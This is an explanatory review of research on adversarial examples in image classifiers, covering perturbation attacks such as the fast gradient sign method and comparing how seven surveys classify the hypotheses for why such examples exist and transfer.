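# Why adversarial examples exist and transfer: how surveys classify and compare the explanations

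## Adversarial examples and what an explanation has to account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a picture and the model is a neural network, a stack of simple numerical operations with settings tuned on labelled data. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that the network labels correctly, and the network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Many such pictures also fool networks other than the one they were made for. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for speech recognition and malware detection too, but according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), most publications deal with recognising objects in images.

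After more than ten years of work, researchers do not agree on why any of this happens. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was no consensus on the fundamental mechanism, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still called the phenomenon's origins mysterious. Both papers then propose their own mechanism, as is typical of the field. More than a dozen reviews since 2017 have collected the many hypotheses that resulted.

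### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for every possible label; its answer is the label with the highest score. The image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

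The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. It is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on y, and large when it puts most of it elsewhere. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's internal parameters, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by changing the image. To choose the direction of the change, the attacker can use the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the image increases slightly.

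The change that the attacker adds is the perturbation, d, and the largest size it may have is the budget, ε (epsilon). The attacker's problem is then:

maximise loss(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε, moving every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

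The bars around d stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size, and the choice of norm affects which perturbations are allowed. Suppose an attacker changes a grey image of four pixels from brightness 100, 150, 200 and 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, to 104, 146, 204 and 46. The L-infinity norm of this perturbation is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 4² + 4² + 4² + 4², which is 8. If the attacker instead adds 8 to the first pixel only, the L2 norm is still 8 but the L-infinity norm doubles to 8. An L-infinity budget of 4 therefore allows the first perturbation and forbids the second, while an L2 budget of 8 allows both. The two norms can differ much more in larger images. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 443.

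The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps between 0 and 1. This norm does not measure what people notice, and Serban and colleagues list how to choose a better one as an open question.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since no one can try every perturbation, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly after all of them. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

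Many of the explanations are geometric and rely on the idea of a decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between any two labels as the set of points where their scores are equal. An adversarial example is a point just across this surface from a natural image, and the distance from the image to the surface is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

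The data manifold is the thin region of input space where natural images supposedly lie. The input space for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in it looks like television static. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. Their other measure gave about 10, so the figure is rough, but both estimates are far below 3,072.

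### The 2013 discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by altering e-mails, and others later used gradients to attack classifiers of handwritten digits. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a person could easily spot these altered digits. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the changes could be surprisingly small.

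They posed the problem the other way round from the formula above. Given an image and a wrong label of their choice, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that made the network return that label. They tried this on networks for handwritten digits, a network trained on YouTube images, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, and it worked for every network and image. AlexNet labelled randomly chosen photographs, all of which it had originally classified correctly, as ostriches after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps out of 255.

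The researchers had expected the exact perturbations to be specific to one training run. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial examples on one network, the source model, and tested them on another, the target model. An adversarial example transfers when a model it was not made for also misclassifies it. The smallest perturbations that made the source misclassify images hardly transferred. A target trained on the other half of the data got 5.9% of the perturbed images wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, the target's error rose to 43%, while noise of that strength produced 2.7%. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the source and this target had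 no training images in common.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" of input space so improbable that random sampling almost never hits them, yet so densely spread that one lies near practically every image. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely nonlinear.

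### The facts to be explained

Later experiments have confirmed and sharpened the first findings, and together they leave five facts for an explanation to cover.

A tiny perturbation can change a classifier's answer on almost any image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network listed for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Small perturbations can also change the answer in many different directions from the same image. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for boundary points in directions at right angles to each other. For a normally trained network, they found more than 50 such directions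 before the perturbations became easy to see. A theory that treats adversarial examples as rare accidents has to explain why every test image has one and why they occur in so many directions.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely fools a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, added random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000 to photographs whose own norm averages about 50,000, and only 10% of the photographs changed label. They estimated that noise would need to be about ten times as large to fool the network on most images. Random changes push the scores up at some pixels and down at others, so their effects mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images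 with random noise at every pixel, and it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network with no such training. An explanation therefore has to account for why attackers can find many adversarial directions even though random noise very rarely hits one.

Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but the rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues compared six digit classifiers and found that between 2% and 87% of the adversarial examples made for one model also fooled another, depending on the pair and the direction. Later papers usually report a fooling rate, which is the share of the examples fooling the source model that also fool the target. Adversarial examples also transfer from neural networks to other kinds of classifier, such as kernel methods. Serban and colleagues take this as a sign that different algorithms arrive at similar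 decision boundaries, which fits the 87% better than the 2%. Transfer should be nearly complete if all models shared the same weakness, and there should be hardly any if each had its own.

Some perturbations work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training photographs to compute a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, then added it to 50,000 other photographs. With a limit of 10 brightness steps per pixel, this changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of them, depending on the classifier. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half the photographs for each of the other five classifiers. This cannot be explained by the neighbourhood of a single image alone, because something about the decision boundaries has to repeat across photographs and classifiers.

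Finally, an explanation has to account for the effects of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, with fresh ones as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers. The inner layer is the attacker's maximisation given above, and the outer layer adjusts the parameters to minimise the resulting worst-case loss. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Transfer to it also nearly vanished, as adversarial examples made on a normally trained copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%.

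It is less clear how much clean accuracy a model has to lose to become robust. The top model on RobustBench combines 93.68% clean accuracy with 73.71% robust accuracy, although it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of clean accuracy between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the budget. Only about half of the matches were exact, and for those the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points. On CIFAR-10, many of the robust models had also trained on extra data that their normally trained counterparts lacked, so the true loss may be higher.

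On small or easy tasks, adversarial training may not reduce accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) saw a similar benefit when training data were scarce, but as they added data, adversarial training began to lower clean accuracy. They also proved that the data distribution alone can make accuracy and robustness conflict, in which case more training data cannot help. In their artificial task, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is hard to tamper with, while many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse those correlations. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but any classifier that reaches 99% this way has a robust accuracy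 of at most 19%. The proof does not settle whether photographs resemble this task.

These results suggest that adversarial examples are neither unavoidable nor the result of a mere oversight in training. A model can withstand attack on 74% of test images, but training it to do so usually lowers its accuracy.

### Two senses of "explanation"

The explanations so far (pockets, linearity and faint features in the data) are hypotheses about what causes adversarial examples. In machine learning, "explanation" also commonly means a heat map that marks the pixels that mattered most for one prediction. Szegedy and colleagues mention methods of this kind, which find the parts of an image that led to a correct classification.

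Explaining one prediction with a heat map is easy to confuse with explaining adversarial examples, partly because both start from the input gradient. An attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, and plotting it as an image produces a simple heat map. But a heat map concerns one image and one model. It can show which pixels changed the answer from "car" to "ostrich" without explaining why another network, trained on other photographs, makes the same mistake.

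The reviews use "explanation", or the related word "interpretation", in both senses. Serban and colleagues write of "hypotheses" for the existence of adversarial examples, which is the causal sense. Yuan and colleagues say they will explore "possible causes". In the same introduction, they cite work that explains and interprets networks, and they hope adversarial examples will make networks easier to interpret. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) is organised around interpretation, defined as methods for describing a model's workings in terms people can understand, and covers how each type of method is used in attack and defence.

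Researchers sometimes use heat maps as evidence for a causal hypothesis. Tsipras and colleagues plotted input gradients for normally and adversarially trained networks and found that the adversarially trained networks' gradients matched what people notice in a picture much more closely. They took this as support for their claim that the two kinds of network rely on different features of the image.

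## The reviews and how they group the explanations

Most reviews of adversarial examples are surveys of attacks and defences, and they give the causes one section or less. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which collects hypotheses and tests several of them in controlled experiments, notes that the research itself also includes far fewer studies of causes than of attacks and defences. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) report that early papers commonly also offered a hypothesis about the cause, while recent papers on attacks aim for higher fooling rates and better transfer.

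The reviews group the hypotheses differently. An idea with its own heading in one review can be a supporting remark in another and missing from a third.

### What each review covers

Yuan and colleagues, whose 2017 survey is the oldest compared here, discuss the causes of adversarial examples in a short subsection. They call the question open and ask whether such examples are an inherent property of deep networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers three kinds of data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) covers only text, but its four explanations (too much non-linearity, too much linearity, a tilted boundary and non-robust features) all come from papers that worked mainly with images. These explanations may not apply to text, because some of them depend on tiny changes to thousands of pixel values, and an attacker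 cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

Two surveys from 2020 discuss the causes at greater length. Serban and colleagues cover only object recognition and relate adversarial examples to security, safety and robustness. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, write for people who design defences. They say that building an attack or a defence usually starts with understanding the causes, and they name methods that came from a hypothesis. For instance, the linearity hypothesis led to the fast gradient sign method and to DeepFool, an attack that treats a network as roughly linear near an image.

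Akhtar and colleagues focus on computer vision research since 2018, following an earlier survey by Akhtar and Mian. More than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences had appeared between the two surveys, and they mainly selected peer-reviewed work from leading venues. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the coverage to attacks on large vision-language models, which take in images and text together. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) covers only classic and representative work, to give researchers a quick impression of the field.

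*Interpreting Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, by Han, Lin and colleagues (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2023), is the review most directly concerned with explanations, which it groups under three perspectives. It uses "interpreting" to mean explaining adversarial examples, whereas the 2020 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* uses the word to mean describing how a model works. The 2020 review distinguishes feature-level methods, for identifying the parts of an input that matter to a prediction, from model-level methods, for examining what the components of the network do. These categories group ways of describing a model, not causes of adversarial examples.

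Two other reviews focus on transfer. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, knew of no earlier survey devoted to transfer, though they knew of several general ones, including those by Serban and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Wiyatno and colleagues (2019). Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than 100 attacks designed to transfer and tested them under the same conditions.

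### How the reviewers sort the explanations

Serban and colleagues list the hypotheses in order of publication and put later evidence about each idea under the paper that first proposed it. This makes the early disputes easy to follow. Szegedy and colleagues' pockets hypothesis comes first, then Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are too linear, and a little later Tanay and Griffin's objection to that argument. But readers can miss a new idea if the reviewers judge it similar to an older one and put it under the older entry.

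Machado and colleagues also go through the hypotheses one at a time, with six headings for why adversarial examples exist and a seventh for why they transfer. They connect some of the hypotheses, such as the one that training sets are too small and the one that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Yuan and colleagues group the explanations partly by where the fault lies. Their heading "model capability" covers both excessive linearity and a decision boundary that runs close to the training data, which makes the two look like descriptions of one weakness. Later reviewers present them as rivals, because Tanay and Griffin proposed the boundary explanation as an alternative to the linearity one.

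Akhtar and colleagues instead group the explanations by the kind of perturbation each one tries to explain. Input-specific perturbations work on the one image they were made for, while input-agnostic, or universal, perturbations work on many images. A final part covers work on features and everything else. This division is reasonable because an explanation of universal perturbations has to hold across images, but it also separates related ideas. Jetley and colleagues found that the directions in image space that give a network its high accuracy also make it vulnerable, and Akhtar and colleagues discuss this under universal perturbations. They discuss a very similar claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that adversarial examples come from useful but fragile features of the data, in the part on features, where they note that the two findings agree. Tsipras and colleagues' work on the conflict between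 accuracy and robustness appears under both input-specific perturbations and features.

Zhang and colleagues give one list of explanations for why adversarial examples exist and another for why they transfer. They treat transfer as one kind of "generalisation", alongside perturbations that work on many images and perturbations that survive changes of lighting, distance or viewing angle. Of these kinds, they list causes only for transfer.

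The table compares seven of the reviews.

| Review | Year | Grouping | Explanations listed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2017 | Short subsection, with a heading for model capability | Different distribution from clean data; linearity; boundary close to the training data; sparse and discontinuous manifold; small errors in high dimensions | Own subsection |
| Serban and colleagues | 2020 | Chronological | Low-probability pockets; linearity; vanishing gradients; boundary tilting, with non-robust features under it; relation to decision boundaries; different distribution; manifold geometry; training resources | Own section |
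| Machado and colleagues | 2020 | One heading for each hypothesis | High non-linearity; linearity; boundary tilting; high-dimensional manifold; too little training data; non-robust features | Own heading beside the hypotheses |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 2021 | Input-specific perturbations; input-agnostic perturbations; features and other sources | Linearity; prediction uncertainty; evolutionary stalling; adversarial subspaces; leaving the manifold; correlated decision boundaries; non-robust features; computational limits; several more | In passing |
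| Gu and colleagues | 2023 | One paragraph on causes | Vulnerable targets and complex source models; non-robust features; overlapping adversarial subspaces; geometry of the weights | Whole subject |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | Existence and transfer separately | Linearity; blind spots or overfitting, with boundary tilting under it; large gradients near boundaries; sensitivity to high frequencies; pockets | Own list of causes |
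| Xu and colleagues | 2025 | One heading for each hypothesis | Low probability; linearity; off-manifold; manifold geometry | Open problem |

Some entries overlap, and reviewers use different names for much the same idea, so the number of entries in a row is a poor measure of how much a review covers. For example, "vanishing gradients" in Serban and colleagues' review closely resembles "evolutionary stalling" in Akhtar and colleagues'. In both accounts, training images stop influencing the network once it classifies them correctly, so they stay close to the decision boundary and a small perturbation can push them across it.

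### Where boundary tilting ends up

Tanay and Griffin's 2016 hypothesis shows why the grouping matters. They suggested that a decision boundary can lie close to the data manifold and at a slight angle to it. A small push off the manifold is then enough to move a natural image across the boundary and change its label.

Serban and colleagues give boundary tilting its own heading. They first describe how Tanay and Griffin criticize the linearity hypothesis, partly by showing that some linear models are not sensitive to adversarial examples. They then explain that Tanay and Griffin suspect the tilt is a form of overfitting, in which the network fits too closely to directions in which the data hardly vary. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by removing the features that vary least, and robustness barely improved. Removing features with low mutual information, which reveal little about the label,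 had a significant effect.

Serban and colleagues introduce the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues at this point, with the phrase "on a similar note". A reader who goes by the headings will miss them. In their summary of the same section, they state that no study has connected non-robust features to the geometry of the data, although the placement suggests a link.

Akhtar and colleagues cite Tanay and Griffin twice in their review, both times under input-specific perturbations and without using the name "boundary tilting". They first cite the work as evidence against linearity. Later they credit Tanay and Griffin with a "manifold assumption", that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold of clean data, and then mention evidence of adversarial examples that stay on it.

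This changes the claim, because boundary tilting is about the position of the decision boundary, while the manifold assumption is about the position of the adversarial examples. The two are compatible, since a tilted boundary puts the nearest adversarial example off the manifold. But an adversarial example on the manifold shows only that tilting cannot cause every adversarial example, not that the hypothesis is false. Someone who knew the hypothesis only from Akhtar and colleagues' account could easily think the evidence was against it.

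Zhang and colleagues put boundary tilting under "blind spots" and overfitting. In their account, training data cannot cover the whole input space, so the network overfits to the data it has and the boundary comes too close to the manifold, either by tilting or by forming small dimples around the data. This makes tilting one effect of overfitting rather than a separate explanation. In a separate discussion of objections, they cite Tanay and Griffin as critics of both linearity and Szegedy and colleagues' pockets. Machado and colleagues keep boundary tilting as a separate heading, but describe it as closer to Szegedy and colleagues' explanation than to Goodfellow and colleagues'.

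The remaining reviews use even less of the hypothesis. Gu and colleagues cite Tanay and Griffin only for the observation that adversarial examples occupy connected regions, which they use to explain transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* keeps the name "tilted boundary" but drops the manifold and the angle, reducing the idea to the fact that a classifier never fits its data exactly, which leaves some room for adversarial examples near the boundary. The 2025 survey by Xu and colleagues omits the hypothesis from its list.

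Two of the seven reviews in the table have a heading for boundary tilting, but six mention the idea or its paper among the causes. Counting headings is therefore a poor way to judge how widely reviewers accept an explanation, or even how many of them know it.

### Shared names and shared evidence

The word "manifold" causes more confusion than any other, because reviewers attach it to at least four claims:

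- The boundary follows the data too closely, by tilting or by forming dimples. Zhang and colleagues call this the "manifold hypothesis".
- Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. This is the "manifold assumption" of Akhtar and colleagues and the "off-manifold hypothesis" of Xu and colleagues. Serban and colleagues call it the "not i.i.d." hypothesis, because it contradicts the usual assumption that all data are independent draws from one distribution.
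- The high-dimensional shape of the data puts almost every correctly classified image close to a misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues proposed this after experiments with artificial data. Serban and colleagues and Xu and colleagues call it "manifold geometry", and Machado and colleagues call it "high dimensional manifold".
- The manifold is sparse and discontinuous, which makes the classifier erratic. Yuan and colleagues mention this version.

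Some of these claims contradict each other. Serban et al. and Machado et al. both report that Gilmer et al. rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. So two reviewers who each list a manifold explanation may be describing opposite views.

Szegedy and colleagues' original hypothesis also has two names. Serban and colleagues and Xu and colleagues name it after the low-probability regions where adversarial examples are supposed to lie. Machado and colleagues name it after the network's high non-linearity, which supposedly creates those regions. Evidence that networks behave almost linearly would count against the version in Machado and colleagues' heading, but it would not by itself settle how large or how common the regions are.

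Reviewers sometimes take different findings from the same paper. In discussing linearity, Machado and colleagues cite experiments by Tabacof and Valle in which shallow classifiers seemed more vulnerable than deep ones. They take this as a sign that the matter is more complicated. Akhtar and colleagues cite the paper mainly for the large size of the regions that adversarial examples occupy, and add that shallow networks were as vulnerable as deep ones. Only the finding reported by Machado and colleagues would suggest that depth protects a network.

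A broad heading can also hide a disagreement. Under "training resources", Serban and colleagues report a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust models can need far more training data than ordinary ones. They present as similar Bubeck and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs exponentially more queries in one formal model of learning. Akhtar and colleagues interpret Bubeck and colleagues almost the opposite way. In their account, limited data can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding it may require an infeasible amount of computation, which weakens the case that robustness needs huge datasets. A larger training set should help if the problem is a lack of data, but it would not remove a computational barrier.

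### Transfer as a separate question

When a review puts all the hypotheses in one list, it is hard to tell which are supposed to explain transfer. Vanishing gradients, for example, may explain why a network's training images lie close to its decision boundary. They do not explain why a perturbation that crosses this boundary should also cross another network's boundary, which requires the two networks to have something in common.

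Zhang and colleagues list several possible reasons for transfer. Different models may learn similar features, weights or decision boundaries, and the regions that contain adversarial examples may overlap between models. Adversarial examples may also fill dense regions of input space, so that classifiers with different boundaries can still misclassify the same inputs. Machado and colleagues cover some of the same ideas in less detail, but begin with a distinction from Papernot and colleagues. Transfer can take place between models with the same kind of learning algorithm, such as two neural networks, or between different kinds, such as a neural network and a support vector machine. An explanation that relies on details of neural networks can account for only the first case. Machado and colleagues also cite the 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues for the view that understanding transfer is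 critical both to explaining adversarial examples and to building safer models.

Akhtar and colleagues have no heading for transfer, so a reader has to search for the relevant material. The overlap of adversarial regions appears under the input-specific explanations, and a finding about skip connections, which let signals bypass some of a network's layers, appears in the part on features and other sources. In their 2025 survey, Xu and colleagues include transfer among the open problems and write that researchers do not yet fully understand the mechanisms behind it.

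Gu and colleagues' survey is entirely about transfer, but it discusses the root causes in only one paragraph, near the end. Most of the survey classifies methods for making adversarial examples transfer better. The paragraph on causes is dense and cites work that the general surveys leave out, such as a study by Waseda and colleagues that separates cases in which two models make the same mistake from cases in which they make different ones.

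Reviewers agree much more closely about these methods. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that transform the input, improve the optimisation, change the loss, alter how the source model is used, or train a second network to generate perturbations. In 2026, Wang and colleagues arrived at much the same five classes and added a sixth for attacks that use several source models at once. Reviewers can easily agree on which step of an attack is new because the steps are explicit, whereas much of the work of classifying a proposed cause is deciding what the claim is.

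The classification of attacks also contains an explanation. According to Gu and colleagues, attackers apply random transformations to the image so that the perturbation does not overfit to the source model. This assumes that a perturbation fails to transfer when it exploits peculiarities of the source model, just as a classifier fails on new images when it has memorised its training set. They use this idea to motivate a family of attacks but do not include it in their paragraph on root causes.

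### What the lists leave out

The clearest omission is in the 2025 survey by Xu and colleagues, whose table of theoretical hypotheses leaves out non-robust features. The table has four entries, and the newest dates from 2018, a year before Ilyas and colleagues published their paper on non-robust features.

All four entries match headings in the survey by Serban and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss in their introduction. Xu and colleagues left out the survey's other four headings: vanishing gradients, boundary tilting, the relation to decision boundaries, and training resources. Serban and colleagues cover non-robust features under boundary tilting, so Xu and colleagues may have lost them by dropping that heading. That would not fully explain the omission, because Xu and colleagues also discuss the survey by Machado and colleagues, which gives non-robust features their own heading.

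The idea does appear elsewhere in Xu and colleagues' survey. Among the defences, they describe a method that separates robust from non-robust patterns of activity inside a network and adjusts the non-robust ones. They also have a section on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Other reviewers use non-robust features to explain both that trade-off and transfer, so Xu and colleagues omit a leading candidate explanation for two facts they consider important.

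Zhang and colleagues have no heading for non-robust features either, but they list a similar hypothesis, that networks are sensitive to high-frequency signals. These signals are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Such detail is correlated with the content of a picture, so a network can learn from it although people barely notice it, which effectively makes it a non-robust feature. The high-frequency hypothesis is narrower, however, and Zhang and colleagues report studies that found networks vulnerable to low-frequency changes as well. Those studies are evidence against the high-frequency hypothesis but not against the broader one about non-robust features.

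A review's purpose explains some of its omissions. Of the seven reviews, only Zhang and colleagues' has an entry for large gradients around decision boundaries. They connect it to two attacks that improve transfer by steering towards regions where the loss is flatter. An explanation that has inspired an attack is more likely to appear in a survey of attacks. Akhtar and colleagues, whose review is broader, include ideas with no obvious use to an attacker. One is that networks ignore many changes to an image that ought to matter. Another comes from research on primate eyes, which sample a scene unevenly. Reddy and colleagues found that copying this uneven sampling made networks more robust.

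None of the seven reviews lists game-theoretic interactions among its explanations. An interaction here is the difference between the joint effect of several perturbed regions and the sum of their separate effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* used interactions to explain transfer, but it came out in 2021, too late for the surveys of 2017 and 2020. Gu and colleagues list it in their bibliography but don't mention it in their paragraph on root causes, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues include it in their lists.

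Akhtar and colleagues do mention game theory, but they describe work by Pal and Vidal in which the players are an attacker and a defender, whereas the work on interactions treats the perturbed regions of a single image as the players. Assuming that the decision boundary is locally linear, Pal and Vidal proved that the fast gradient sign method and a defence called randomised smoothing form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Their result describes each side's best strategy given that adversarial examples exist, and does not explain why they exist or transfer.

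Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is also missing from all seven lists. Gorton and Lewis published their case for it in 2025, and even the most recent survey, by Xu and colleagues, was submitted to its journal in July 2024.

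## Gradients and linearity

Six of the seven reviews in the table above list linearity as a cause of adversarial examples, making it the most common explanation among them. Goodfellow and colleagues began their argument for it with a linear classifier.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, the score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the image and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the label. Adding a perturbation d to the image gives:

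w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

The score therefore shifts by w·d, whatever the image. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest upward shift by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, which is d = ε sign(w). (Reversing every sign gives the largest downward shift.) Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and all the contributions point the same way:

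w·d = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget ε does not.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, every weight has size 0.1, and ε is 0.01. Each input contributes 0.001, so the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 1.0. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.001 times the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation would change the label of an image with a score of 0.5, but a typical random one would not. With 100,000 inputs, the aligned shift would be 100 and the random one about 0.3.

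This explains why random noise is weak. It also suggests why one perturbation can work on many images, since the best perturbation d for a linear classifier depends only on the weights.

An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore changes of that size, but a linear classifier can't because it adds them up across all the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside a picture).

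Deep networks are not linear overall, but their designers make them close to linear because such networks are easier to train. A common building block, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that a network is linear enough around an image for the input gradient to take the place of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

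d = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the true label, and ∇ₓ J the input gradient. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a network, the formula is only as good as the linear approximation, so its success rate tests the linearity hypothesis.

### What the attack achieved

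Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on several kinds of model. The table gives each model's error rate on the perturbed images and its average confidence in the wrong answers, where they reported it.

| Model | Images | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
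| Maxout network (piecewise linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The RBF network is the strongly nonlinear model in this group, and it is confident only about images near a learned centre. It got more than half the perturbed digits wrong, but with almost no confidence, as the hypothesis predicts for a model that does not extrapolate linearly. The averaged networks did no better than a single one, which counts against the idea that each network has its own random quirks.

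A perturbation limit of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the brightness range. People can see a change that large, though they can still read the digits. The MNIST results therefore show that one gradient step is enough to find a damaging direction, but not that an invisible change is enough to cause errors. The GoogLeNet experiment is better evidence that invisible changes can cause errors, because its perturbation is no larger than the smallest brightness step in an image file.

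Goodfellow and colleagues also perturbed one image along the gradient-sign direction and recorded the network's scores as the perturbation size, ε, increased. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer.

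"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks need not be vulnerable. A network with a hidden layer can give different training images different scores while keeping its output nearly constant around each one, which a linear model cannot do. Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The paper also describes experiments on models with strongly nonlinear, quadratic units. Every one that resisted attack had a high error on its training set, so the paper suggests that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

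### Do more inputs make a classifier easier to fool?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that having more inputs does not make the shift larger relative to the original score. The shift w·d and the score w·x both grow with the number of inputs, so their ratio stays constant, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. A larger image is therefore no easier to attack.

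They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the perturbed digits looked much the same at both sizes.

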